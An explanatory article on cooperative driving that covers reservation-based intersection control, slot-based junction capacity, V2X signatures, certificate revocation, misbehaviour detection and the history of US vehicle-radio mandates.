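Car B would reach the north-east tile before car A had left it, so the manager rejects B's request. Under Dresner and Stone's rules, B can send another request half a second later. By then it has braked gently to 13 metres per second (about 47 km/h) and is due to arrive at 5.04 seconds. The tile is free from 5.02 seconds, including the margin, so the manager accepts. Car B arrives a third of a second late, without slowing further.

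Early versions of the scheme could bring traffic almost to a stop. Cars had to hold a constant speed inside the junction, so a car that had slowed down took longer to cross, which made the next car slow down even more. Dresner and Stone solved this by letting cars accelerate as they crossed. Cars further back in a queue also reserved tiles that the car at the front needed, so the manager now gives priority to the car nearest the junction in each lane.

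Besides systems that divide the junction into tiles, the survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) describes some that reserve the whole junction for one car and others that reserve only the points where paths cross. In the most flexible kind, cars may use the opposing lanes if nothing is in the way.

### The simulated delays

Dresner and Stone's main simulation had three lanes in each direction, a speed limit of 90 km/h and one car in ten turning. Every car drove itself and followed the rules, and none skidded. The average delay rose to only 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. When the manager made every car stop before crossing, the delay was about 3 seconds even in light traffic.

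Dresner and Stone compared reservations with traffic lights in a simplified simulation, with one lane each way and no turning. At about one car a second, traffic exceeded the capacity of lights with periods of 10 to 50 seconds, while reservations on a four-tile grid added less than a tenth of a second of delay per car. They describe this as a hundredfold improvement. But the delay at an overloaded light levels off only because the simulator runs out of room for new cars, so the ratio depends partly on how much road is simulated. Their lights also ran on fixed timings, whereas many real lights respond to traffic.

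### Slots and groups

Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, used queueing theory to calculate how much traffic a slot-based intersection of two single-lane roads could carry. Each approaching car reports its earliest possible arrival time, and an intersection manager assigns it a slot, much as air traffic control assigns landing times. The car then adjusts its speed to arrive at the start of its slot.

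A car can follow closely behind another from the same road, but it needs a longer gap behind one from the crossing road. In the calculation, each switch between roads costs an extra 1.47 seconds. If cars cross in groups of k from each road, and cars within a group are s seconds apart, the average time per car is

s + 1.47/k

With s at 1 second, the junction can carry the following traffic.

| Order of crossing | Cars an hour, both roads together |
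|---|---|
| Alternating one by one | 1,460 |
| First come, first served, random arrivals | 2,070 |
| Groups of 5 | 2,780 |
| Groups of 10 | 3,140 |
| No switching | 3,600 |

Tachet and colleagues found that letting cars through in order of arrival raised capacity only slightly above that of a fixed-time traffic light. The doubled capacity they claim comes from letting cars through in groups, and is the limit approached as the groups get larger. A traffic light also groups cars, but it loses 5 to 8 seconds at each change. The slot system loses less time because the next group arrives on schedule and already moving.

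Grouping also reduced the average delay, even though some cars had to let a group from the other road go first.

| Traffic, cars an hour | Traffic light | First come, first served | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 5.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 1,440 | 10.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 1,760 | 99.8 s | 5.1 s | 2.6 s |

At 1,760 cars an hour, the traffic light is almost at capacity, which explains its very long delay. In lighter traffic, slots save a driver only 4 or 5 seconds. In a separate simulation in *Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios*, a slot-based junction reached its limit at 650 to 750 cars an hour in each lane.

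### When traffic lights do better

Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) showed in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* that serving cars in order of arrival can be worse than a traffic light. In their simplest example, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane side road. During each of two six-second intervals, six cars arrive on the main road and two on the side road, twice as many as the junction can handle.

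A traffic light that favours the main road lets all twelve main-road cars through without delay. The four side-road cars wait 12 seconds each, for a total of 48 seconds. Under a first-come, first-served rule, three main-road cars and one side-road car cross in each interval, and the total delay is 96 seconds. The delay doubles because each side-road car blocks three lanes.

Reservations can also break up a "green wave", in which lights along a main road turn green in sequence as a group of cars arrives. A car on a long, empty side road can request its tiles before the group has left the previous junction. In a third example, a light had discouraged drivers from taking a short cut along a side road. Without the light, all 1,800 cars an hour took the side road, which could carry only 1,200, so the queue grew by 600 cars every hour.

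Levin and colleagues then simulated parts of Austin, Texas, with every car able to make reservations. The table gives average travel times per vehicle.

| Network | Ordinary control | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Two main roads and nearby side streets | 26.4 min | 32.5 min |
| I-35 motorway, at 70% of expected traffic | 5.4 min | 15.6 min |
| Downtown | 15.5 min | 7.5 min |

Ordinary control meant traffic lights, except on the motorway, where cars merged without them. Reservations worked well downtown because most crossing streets there are similar in size and drivers can avoid a congested junction.

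These results are evidence against the first-come, first-served rule more than against reservations in general. A manager can reproduce any traffic light by accepting requests only for times when the light would be green, so a well-chosen rule need never do worse than a light. *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles* (Levin, 2017) describes a manager that assigns reservations itself instead of answering requests one by one. But a better rule at one junction might not prevent the short-cut problem, because the queue forms elsewhere.

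Patel (2019), in *Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that using reservations at fewer than half of the junctions and lights at the rest worked best in downtown Austin. Travel times were shorter than with reservations everywhere. Reservations worked best at consecutive junctions along busy roads.

Patel also separated the effect of reservations from that of faster-reacting cars. On the two main roads in the table, human drivers averaged 26 minutes at full demand with traffic lights. Self-driving cars that reacted in half a second took 2 minutes with the same lights and 32 minutes with reservations. In the model, these quick reactions nearly double the road's capacity, an optimistic assumption for cars that follow by radar alone. Even so, much of the congestion that reservations are meant to relieve might disappear if cars followed one another more closely through green lights.

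### Why a clear view is not enough

Suppose car B in the first example can see car A perfectly from the start. At 13 metres per second, B needs about 19 metres to stop, so its last chance to stop comes 1.4 seconds before it enters the junction. At that moment, A is still 5 metres outside the junction and could brake, or turn instead of going straight. To cross just behind A, B has to rely on A keeping to its path and timing, and B cannot get a commitment to either by measuring A's position and speed with sensors.

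Better sight does not settle who goes first either, but a right-of-way rule does. A cautious car following that rule will leave a much larger gap than the one in the reservation example, which is about 0.2 seconds. In *LAST-V2X* (2026), two simulated cars on crossing roads made their own decisions, helped by radio messages. The later car gave way in all ten runs, and the two passed through the same area about 2 seconds apart.

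*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) describes a university campus trial in which real automated vehicles approached a blind junction where a roadside unit shared what its sensors detected. The vehicles slowed earlier and more smoothly, and stopped with more room to spare, when the system also coordinated their responses than when each vehicle planned for itself. Both conditions included shared perception, so the coordination probably caused the improvement, though one small trial cannot show how it would work in heavy traffic.

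Onboard sensing is enough at a four-way stop because every car stops, the order of arrival is visible, and a car moving off at walking pace can stop again almost immediately. Waymo's taxis crossed thousands of dark traffic signals in San Francisco this way. But stopping from 50 km/h and speeding up again at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared adds about 7 seconds to the trip, even if nobody else is there.

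A roundabout avoids most of that delay without a radio. An entering car gives way only to traffic already on the roundabout, and at 25 km/h it can stop within about 7 metres, so it can wait until it sees a gap. In light traffic, slowing to 25 km/h and speeding up again adds less than 2 seconds, not counting the slow trip around the island. Reservations therefore help most at busy junctions, where cars would otherwise queue for a gap, or where there is no room for a roundabout.

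Cars could also coordinate among themselves without a central manager. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed this for small junctions. A related chapter, *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that this approach provides many of the benefits of a central manager in light to moderate traffic. A town would not need to install a computer at every stop sign, but all the cars would still need radios.

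### Lost messages, breakdowns and pedestrians

With reservations, lost messages can force a car to slow down or stop, but they do not cause collisions. A car that receives no confirmation acts as if it has no reservation, while a manager that has sent one keeps the tiles reserved for that car. If 90% of messages get through and losses are independent, a request and its reply both arrive 81% of the time, and four attempts in a row fail about once in 770 cases.

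A breakdown inside the junction is far more dangerous. If car A stopped instantly in the north-east tile at 4.5 seconds, B would be 7 metres from the junction. If B took half a second to react, it would hit A at about 45 km/h. Dresner and Stone's cars also ignore their own sensors while crossing, because the planned near misses look like imminent collisions.

They tested this by stopping one car abruptly in a busy simulated junction. The table gives the average number of cars that crashed, including the stopped car.

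| Manager's response | Three lanes each way | Six lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Refuses all new requests | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also broadcasts an emergency stop that every car receives | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The last two rows assume that the manager is notified of the crash immediately. With a 5-second delay, the emergency message brought almost no benefit.

Dresner and Stone argue that the scheme could still be safer overall. Even if a typical crash today involved only one car, a 70% drop in crashes would offset a rise to 3.2 cars per crash, and they expected a larger drop because human error contributes to most crashes. But self-driving cars might avoid those errors without a reservation system, and Waymo's taxis already have very few injury crashes at ordinary junctions. A reservation system would have to match that record while leaving much smaller gaps between cars.

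Pedestrians and most cyclists cannot send requests. Dresner and Stone suggest push-button crossings, where the manager would keep cars out of the way while people cross. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second needs about 12 seconds to cross four lanes. If someone presses the button every minute, those lanes close for at least a fifth of the time, and cars queue much as they do at a traffic light. Someone who steps out without pressing the button is in greater danger, because a car that brakes for them will miss its slot and may stop in another car's path.

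### Sharing the junction with human drivers

Dresner and Stone also designed a version for mixed traffic, in which human drivers obey ordinary lights. A self-driving car can cross on red if it has a reservation and its path avoids every lane with a green light. The manager cannot locate the human drivers, so it allows for one coming from any of those lanes.

That leaves few free paths. *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (Sharon and Stone, 2017) reports that this version brings little or no improvement until 90% of cars are equipped. Above that share, the junction can give human drivers a green light in one lane at a time, which leaves most of the junction free for reservations. But when 5% of drivers were human, those human drivers waited longer in light traffic than they would have at ordinary lights.

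Sharon and Stone's own version uses roadside detectors to count the cars in each lane. If there are more cars than reservation requests, the manager treats one of them as human-driven and protects that lane's green path. Otherwise, it can let a self-driving car cross the path. In simulation, this reduced delays for equipped cars even when they made up only 1% of traffic. The benefit goes to their owners, since so few cars can hardly relieve congestion for everyone.

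The method is safe only if the detectors miss nobody. If a detector missed a motorcycle, the manager could send a car across its path. The method also requires human drivers not to change lanes near the junction. *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022) extends the method to lights that respond to traffic, where the manager does not know in advance exactly when a light will change. In an accompanying *Technical Report*, Parks-Young and Sharon criticise most research on these junctions for ignoring human drivers and relying on simplistic simulations.

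More recent simulations give no clear threshold either. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) reports that performance improves until about 60% of vehicles are connected and automated, then levels off. But in its own results, delays rose once the share passed 20%, and at 100% they were about the same as with no equipped cars. Safety violations fell by 9% to 13%, but the number of cars that got through the intersection hardly changed.

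A plan that is best for traffic as a whole may be bad for some drivers, a problem that Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*. They score each car's choices for progress, comfort and safety, then construct a total score that rises whenever a car improves its own score. When the total is at its highest, no car can do better by changing its plan alone. The software also compares human drivers' actions with its predictions and updates its estimate of their preferences.

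In simulation, this method was safer and more efficient than the alternatives at every share of equipped vehicles that Fang and colleagues tested. But they assume that the system receives by radio the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, including those with human drivers. In real traffic, it would have to get that information from sensors, with errors and gaps.

### Trials with real vehicles

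Fang and colleagues also tested their method on the road with two or three real automated cars. The human-driven cars were virtual, so the real cars could not crash into them. The tests show that the software can control real cars, but they don't show how human drivers would respond to the automated cars.

Another test that combined real and virtual vehicles showed why timing is difficult. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), one automated car braked more gently than in the simulation, which triggered the other car's emergency response. A manager can allow for such differences with wider margins, but these reduce capacity. In the first example, each car occupies the shared tile for 0.57 seconds, so widening the margin from 0.2 seconds to 1 second would roughly halve the number of cars that could use it.

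Other researchers have used model cars. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes five connected cars at one-fifteenth scale crossing a junction at up to half a metre per second. When a human drove one of the cars, the system let that car cross before it resumed managing the others. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) demonstrates crossings without stops or signals. None of these trials sent a dense stream of full-size cars through a junction, so the large gains in capacity have been shown only in calculations and simulations.

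### Traffic lights that broadcast their timing

In a much simpler form of cooperation, some traffic lights already broadcast signal phase and timing messages. A car that receives them can adjust its speed to the next change of the light, even when the signal is out of its cameras' view.

Suppose a car is 200 metres from a red light that will turn green in 20 seconds. At 50 km/h, it would arrive about 6 seconds early and have to stop. If it knows the timing, it can slow gently to 34 km/h and arrive as the light changes. It loses about half its kinetic energy instead of all of it, and gets back up to speed about 3 seconds sooner than from a standing start. Hybrid and electric cars recover some of the energy when they brake, so they have less to gain.

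FHWA's *Optimizing Vehicle Trajectories at Fixed-Time Traffic Signal Intersections Using Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) describes automated vehicles that make these adjustments themselves. They can also speed up within the limit to catch a green light, or slow down early when it is about to end. Cars that are still moving when they reach the stop line can cross closer together. *Advanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2025) reports that this lets more cars through and reduces delay, even when the lights adapt to traffic.

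Measured fuel savings depend heavily on whether researchers count single approaches or whole trips. In a field evaluation published by the U.S. Department of Energy, equipped cars used 10% to 20% less fuel than neighbouring cars when the timing information helped. But it helped at only about 15% of arrivals, mostly by letting the car brake more gently at the end of a green light. Over an average trip, the saving was less than about 1%.

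Most other tests give results for selected approaches. CE-CERT, a research centre at the University of California, Riverside, tested a truck at six connected signals in Carson, California. The truck saved 9% when advised to speed up and 4% when advised to slow down. Caltrans, the state's transportation department, found savings of 0% to 22%, depending on the situation, at lights that respond to traffic. Such lights are harder to use because a car arriving on another road can change their timing.

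Buses may benefit more because they are heavy and stop often. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory System for Buses* (2022) reports that speed advice reduced fuel use by 22% and travel time by 6% in field tests in Virginia. The department's *A Simulation Study of an Urban Corridor* (2025) reports savings of about 5% in travel time and 13% in time spent standing still on a simulated corridor in Trento, Italy.

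Speed advice works for a single equipped car, as long as the lights on its route broadcast. A queue at the light can spoil the timing, because the car needs to arrive when the queue has cleared, and the signal message alone does not include how long that will take. The car's own sensors can detect the queue once it comes into view. In one example from the Department of Energy's evaluation, an ordinary car saved fuel by following an equipped one, because it had to make the same gentle approach.

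## Deciding whether to trust a message

An autonomous car risks little by adjusting its speed to a traffic light's broadcast timing, because its cameras can check the light before the car reaches the stop line. When it brakes for a vehicle hidden behind a building, its cameras cannot confirm that the vehicle is there, so it has to rely on a radio message from an unknown sender.

A lidar reading can be wrong, but the vehicle takes it with its own instrument, whose errors its engineers have studied. A status message reports a measurement that another vehicle made with unknown equipment in unknown condition. The message can be false because an outsider with a radio forged it, because someone altered a certified car to send false data, or because an unaltered car has its own position wrong. Digital signatures deal well with forgery, but they don't help in the other two cases, because a certified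 car's signature is valid even when the data it sends is false.

### Signatures and what they cost

Each car holds a private key, which is a secret number stored in a protected chip, and a matching public key. Its computer combines the private key with the contents of a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. An authority issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to an approved device. A higher authority vouches for that authority, and the chain ends at a root authority that the receiver already trusts. The signed message includes the time, so a receiver can also reject a recording of an old message.

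*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American design in detail. It uses signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Each signature takes 64 bytes and a certificate typically adds 100 to 150, so the two can make up about half of a 350-byte status message. Cars can save space by attaching the certificate to only some messages. If a car attaches it twice a second, a receiver that has just come into range may wait up to half a second before it can verify the car's messages. A car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in that time.

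Signing and verifying delay a message by only a few milliseconds, but a receiver on a busy channel may get 1,000 messages a second. If each check takes 2 milliseconds, one processor could check only half of them. Manufacturers can fit chips that check messages faster, or have the software first check the messages that could affect the car's path.

Signatures may also have to get longer. Brecht and colleagues note that a large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve signatures. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, an American standard meant to resist such computers, is 2,420 bytes long. A DSRC radio would need 3.2 milliseconds to send it, about seven times as long as an entire status message takes now.

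### Changing certificates to protect privacy

If a car used one certificate for years, anyone with receivers along the roads could record where it went, and detecting it outside a home would suggest who owned it. The certificates for status messages therefore contain no name or number plate, and cars keep changing them. Under the American design, a car gets at least 20 certificates for each week and might switch between them every five minutes.

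The Ann Arbor trial used a different certificate for every five minutes, or 105,120 a year. A car that is on the road for an hour a day would leave more than 95% of them unused. With 20 reusable certificates a week, it needs just over 1,000 a year. For 300 million vehicles, that still comes to about 300 billion a year, while the largest certificate system that Brecht and colleagues knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion. Because all 20 reusable certificates are valid at once, someone who gains control of one car's cryptographic keys can also imitate 20 cars.

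Cars change certificates to stop someone with receivers in two distant places from working out that the same car passed both. Someone who receives all of a car's messages can still follow it through a change, because one car seems to vanish and another appears in the same place a tenth of a second later.

Changing certificates also protects a car that sends false data. A vehicle that detects the false data at one junction may not recognise the sender at the next, and two reports about the same car may contain different certificates.

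### Excluding a car from the system

A vehicle that receives suspicious messages can report them to a misbehaviour authority. To find out whether two reported certificates belong to the same car, the authority needs help from the organisation that issued them and from one of two linkage authorities. Brecht and colleagues split the records this way so that no single organisation can track a driver.

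To exclude a car, the misbehaviour authority adds it to a revocation list, which other vehicles download and use to reject its messages. Listing every certificate separately would make the file enormous. Instead, each certificate contains a linkage value, which the issuer calculates from two numbers, one from each linkage authority:

linkage value = first number XOR second number

XOR compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Each number comes from a secret seed, and a one-way calculation turns each week's seed into the next. Once the misbehaviour authority publishes the car's two current seeds, any receiver can work out the car's linkage values for this week and later weeks. It can't work out the values for earlier weeks, so the car's trips in those weeks stay private.

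Each entry on the certificate revocation list takes about 40 bytes, and Brecht and colleagues expect every car to have room for at least 10,000 entries. That is enough to list one vehicle in 30,000 in a fleet of 300 million. If more vehicles than that are faulty or altered, a car with the minimum storage has to choose which entries to keep, for example those for its own region.

The list also takes time to spread. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) describes a "vulnerability window" in which other vehicles still accept an offender's certificates. In a simulation that Brecht and colleagues cite, a list sent from a single roadside unit spread across Zurich within a few hours as cars passed it to one another. Revocation can therefore limit how long a car keeps sending false data, but it can't stop the first false message.

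### The American and European systems

Signatures are useful only between devices that trust each other's root authorities. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) reports that the United States and Canada have no commonly accepted policy for certificate providers. If a car and a roadside unit use providers whose roots don't trust each other, each will reject the other's messages. 5GAA proposes a shared list of trusted roots, which would need signatures from three of five independent "electors".

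The European Union has a common policy and a central trust list. The European Commission publishes both on a website that it describes as still being piloted. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium (2020), an industry group, described three levels of the list. In its description, the highest level required full audits and allowed no exceptions to the policy. Companies can run their own roots within this system. TÜV NORD's *Trust Service Providers for Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems (C-ITS)* lists a certification of Volkswagen's root service that was valid until February 2026.

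### When an honest car has its position wrong

Status messages include the sender's estimate of its own accuracy, so the ego vehicle can treat an imprecise position as an area instead of a point. But this estimate is least reliable where positioning is worst. Between tall buildings, a satellite signal may reach the sender only after bouncing off a wall. The longer path can shift the calculated position by ten metres or more, and the satellite receiver may not detect the error.

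Two cars on the same street share some satellite positioning errors, such as those from the upper atmosphere, which partly cancel when software calculates the distance between the cars. These errors don't cancel if the ego vehicle finds its own position by comparing lidar data with a map, as Waymo's vehicles do.

A position error along the road does limited harm at the blind corner. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3 metres in about 0.2 seconds, so an ego vehicle that plans to cross one second after the other car still has about 0.8 seconds to spare. A sideways error can make the other car appear to be in the wrong lane. Brecht and colleagues describe a car that deliberately reports its position 3 metres to one side and triggers warnings in oncoming cars. An ordinary satellite positioning error can look the same, so a receiver often can't tell whether the error is deliberate. The receiver should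 disregard the message either way, and the American system can exclude both faulty and malicious senders.

### Checking the contents

Software can first check whether a message is physically plausible. A car that reports a steady 14 metres per second should move 1.4 metres between messages sent a tenth of a second apart. If its reported position jumps 10 metres, it would have to be travelling at 100 metres per second, and the software can reject the message. Such checks catch many faults and crude falsifications, but not a false track that follows the road at a believable speed.

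The ego vehicle can also check a message against reports from other vehicles. If several of them share detections of a junction and none includes a car that the message places in the middle of it, that car may not exist. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which neighbours' observations exposed a "ghost" car at a T-junction. However, the ego vehicle can't just count how many reports agree, because one altered car may have 20 valid identities, and an honest neighbour may miss a real car when something blocks its view.

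The strongest check on a message is the ego vehicle's own sensors, which can show that a reported car isn't there. They can also measure the error in a sender's reported position while the sender is in view, and the software can keep correcting for that error after the sender disappears behind a lorry.

When another car is hidden around a blind corner, it comes into view too late for onboard sensors to check its message in time to help. A message is most valuable when the sensors can't detect the object and so can't check the message. It often adds little once they can confirm it.

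Other evidence can reduce this problem but not remove it. A roadside unit doesn't move, so its operator can survey its position accurately. The strength and direction of a radio signal also give some indication of where the transmitter is, although reflections from buildings distort both.

### How well detectors work

Researchers usually test misbehaviour detectors on simulated traffic where they know which messages are false. *VeReMi* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) was the first widely used dataset of this kind and contains five types of false position. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) increases the number of attack types to 15, adds sensor errors and changing certificates, and uses different parts of Ingolstadt for training and testing. According to VeReMi's *Datasets*, its attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 edition.

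Results on the VeReMi data vary widely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) trained a detector to work when some data are missing. With 20% of the data missing at random, it had an F1 score of 0.88 for detecting cars that kept reporting one fixed position. A detector gets that score if, for example, it finds 88% of the false messages and 88% of its alarms are correct. This is a modest result for one of the easiest falsifications to catch, since a moving car can't stay in one place. They also found that an attacker who exploited the gaps could often evade the detector.

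*Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) reports much weaker results. It scores detectors by the share of attacks they catch minus the share of honest messages they flag, so guessing scores zero. On VeReMi, its own detector caught 63% of attacks but scored only 0.05, which implies it also flagged about 58% of honest messages. When the researchers left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on it, every detector they tried did little better than guessing. This test is more informative than one on familiar attacks, because a driverless car is likely to meet attacks its designers did not anticipate.

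The datasets also contain far more attackers than ordinary traffic is likely to. In VeReMi NextGen, one vehicle in five is an attacker. Suppose a detector flags 90% of dishonest senders and 1% of honest ones. If one sender in five is dishonest, 96% of the flagged senders are dishonest, but if only one in 1,000 is, that falls to 8%. Most of the information the vehicle discards would then be good.

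*CATS* (2025) measured this trade-off in simulations of Berlin and Boston. When 2.5% of vehicles had faulty sensors and another 2.5% were attackers, its method let through 257 times fewer bad messages than an older reputation system tuned to block them. But it dropped about three times as many good messages as a version of the older system tuned to keep them. The researchers consider this reasonable for automated vehicles, but the harm depends on which messages the filter drops. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that discarding a genuine emergency-braking message is itself a safety failure.

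### Onboard sensors can be deceived too

An attacker can falsify sensor data as well as messages. Gaber and colleagues cite simulations of attacks that blind cameras, disrupt lidar or supply false satellite positions.

An attack on a camera or lidar usually requires equipment near the target or in its view, and overlapping sensors of different kinds make the attack harder. A false radio message can reach every equipped car within several hundred metres. If the message is signed, however, it leaves evidence that investigators can trace to a device, unlike a bright light shone at a camera. Messages can also help reveal a sensor failure. If three nearby cars report a lorry ahead but the ego vehicle's sensors show an open road, the ego vehicle has good reason to slow down.

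### Ignore it, slow down or brake hard

When a message about a hidden car passes every available check but the sensors can't confirm it, the ego vehicle can ignore it, slow down or brake hard. The table shows the effects of braking needlessly for one second from 50 km/h. It assumes that another car is following one second (13.9 metres) behind, and that its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

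| Response | Ego vehicle's speed after one second | Result for the car behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the message | 50 km/h | Gap stays at 13.9 m |
| Slow gently, at 2 m/s² | 43 km/h | Gap shrinks to 11.6 m |
| Brake partially, at 4 m/s² | 36 km/h | Gap shrinks to 8.7 m |
| Brake hard, at 9 m/s² | 18 km/h | Collision at a relative speed of 13 km/h |

If the ego vehicle kept braking hard until it stopped, the car behind would hit it at about 43 km/h. Even rare false alarms would add up. If each of 3,000 taxis received 100 reports of hidden vehicles a day, and one report in 10,000 were false but passed every check, the fleet would have 30 false alarms a day. Passengers may hardly notice if the taxis slow gently, but hard braking will cause more of the rear-end collisions that already make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

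In functional safety practice, engineers assign a function an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, based on how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Level D requires the strongest assurance. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues, 2025) states that data used to trigger full-force braking must meet level B, while V2X data do not currently meet even level A. Signing V2X messages doesn't solve this, because a signature gives no assurance about the sender's satellite receiver or software.

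For this reason, the Bosch design described earlier allows only partial braking when a message is the only evidence of danger. It also waits until the last moment when that braking could still prevent the crash, which at 50 km/h is about 1.9 seconds before impact. Many false alarms should resolve themselves before then.

A rule that messages may make the vehicle more cautious but never less would limit the harm further. A false message could then delay the vehicle or block traffic, but it could not make the vehicle speed up into danger. The simulation by Gaber and colleagues shows what can happen without this rule. A stationary car reported a speed of 166 km/h, and the car behind accelerated into it. In another case, a car moved off because of a false report, and its own truthful messages then led a second car to follow.

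Their crash totals are less informative. In the simulation, 374 of 1,870 vehicles were attackers, and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to messages. False speed reports raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105, but only 17 of the 105 involved a car that was acting on false data. The researchers ran each case once. They also switched off the simulator's safe-speed check while a car was following a message-based command, so the results do not apply to a vehicle whose radar can override radio messages.

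The rule limits what V2X can offer, because several of its largest benefits depend on messages that make a vehicle less cautious. A car can keep its speed at a blind corner only if it trusts a report that the side road is empty. Reserved intersection slots and very short platooning gaps require similar trust. This trust is easier to justify between two trucks that belong to one operator, which can inspect both, than between vehicles with unrelated owners.

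Companies seldom publish how their software weighs its inputs, so it is hard to establish whether any automated vehicle on sale or in service brakes on a message alone. The American security design assumed that V2V messages would only warn drivers. Its risk assessment therefore concluded that hacking the certificate system would not directly endanger lives, and that the main risk was drivers switching off a system that gave too many false warnings. That reasoning no longer holds if the vehicle brakes by itself. 5GAA's draft policy does not authorise the use of certificates where it "could lead directly to death, personal injury or severe environmental damage". Its examples are nuclear plants and aircraft navigation, but a car that brakes hard on an unconfirmed message seems to fit the description too.

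## Getting enough vehicles equipped: the United States, China and India

A vehicle can't receive messages from a car without a radio. If a share p of vehicles is equipped and they mix at random with the rest, two vehicles that meet have a p² chance of being able to exchange messages. If 4% of vehicles are equipped, that chance is 0.16%, or one encounter in 625. A roadside unit can communicate with any equipped vehicle, so a vehicle arriving at a junction with a unit has a p chance of being able to exchange messages with it.

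A law that requires radios in new vehicles raises p only as fast as people replace their old vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026) puts the U.S. fleet at over 284 million vehicles, and Americans buy roughly 16 million new ones a year. The table shows how long a mandate covering every new vehicle would take to equip a given share of the fleet, under two assumptions about which vehicles owners scrap.

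| Equipped share | Two vehicles can exchange messages | Years needed if owners scrap the oldest first | Years needed if scrapping is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 6% | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 25% | 9 | 12 |
| 75% | 56% | 13 | 24 |
| 90% | 81% | 16 | 40 |

The equipped share of the fleet would fall between the figures in the last two columns, because most scrapped vehicles are old but crashes also remove new ones. People drive newer vehicles more, so the equipped share of traffic would rise somewhat faster than the share of the fleet.

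If a share q of junctions have roadside units, a vehicle arriving at a random junction can use one with probability p × q. This is higher than p², the probability that two random vehicles both have radios, as long as q is larger than p. Until a quarter of vehicles have radios, a city that equips a quarter of its junctions therefore gives drivers more chances to exchange messages at junctions than V2V does, though the units don't help away from the equipped junctions.

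### The American mandate that never took effect

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages American radio spectrum, reserved 75 megahertz near 5.9 gigahertz for DSRC, but carmakers hardly used it. Cadillac put V2V radios in one model in 2017. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would start fitting them in 2021, but suspended the plan in 2019.

NHTSA tried to break the deadlock in January 2017 by proposing to require DSRC radios in all new cars and light trucks. It estimated the cost at about $135 to $301 per new vehicle, or $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion a year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), the current national plan for V2X, repeats NHTSA's estimate that, with every vehicle equipped, the two intersection warnings described earlier would prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes a year, save 987 to 1,366 lives and avoid losses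 of $55 billion to $74 billion.

The plan describes this as 13% to 18% of all reported crashes. American police recorded about 6 million crashes a year at the time, so the correct share is nearer 7% to 10%. The higher percentages probably refer only to crashes between light vehicles.

At full deployment, the estimated benefits are more than ten times the costs, but the costs begin with the first equipped car. If the benefits grow with p², they roughly equal the annual cost when a quarter of vehicles are equipped, at $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion a year. The figures in the table imply that equipping a quarter of vehicles takes four or five years, so a rule that covered every new vehicle from 2021 would have reached that share by about now.

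NHTSA never issued the rule. In November 2020 the FCC opened the lower 45 megahertz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, citing how few people used DSRC. It kept 30 megahertz for vehicles and chose C-V2X for it. DSRC and C-V2X radios cannot decode each other's signals, so a requirement to install DSRC no longer made sense. The Department of Transportation withdrew the proposal in November 2023.

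The change also left C-V2X without final rules for four years. Road agencies and companies that wanted to use it in the meantime had to apply for waivers, and by April 2024 the FCC had granted 50. The FCC adopted the final rules in November 2024 and gave DSRC users two years to leave the band. Agencies that bought DSRC roadside units with public money must replace them or switch them off.

### The 2024 plan and its targets

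The Department of Transportation published its national plan in August 2024. The plan sets goals for three periods.

| Period | National Highway System with V2X | Signalised intersections with V2X, 75 largest metropolitan areas | Vehicles with direct radios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 20% | 25% | Two carmakers producing them or committed to do so |
| 2029–2031 | 50% | 50% | 5 models, at least 2 of them heavy or commercial |
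| 2032–2036 | 100% | 85% | 20 models, at least 12 of them heavy or commercial |

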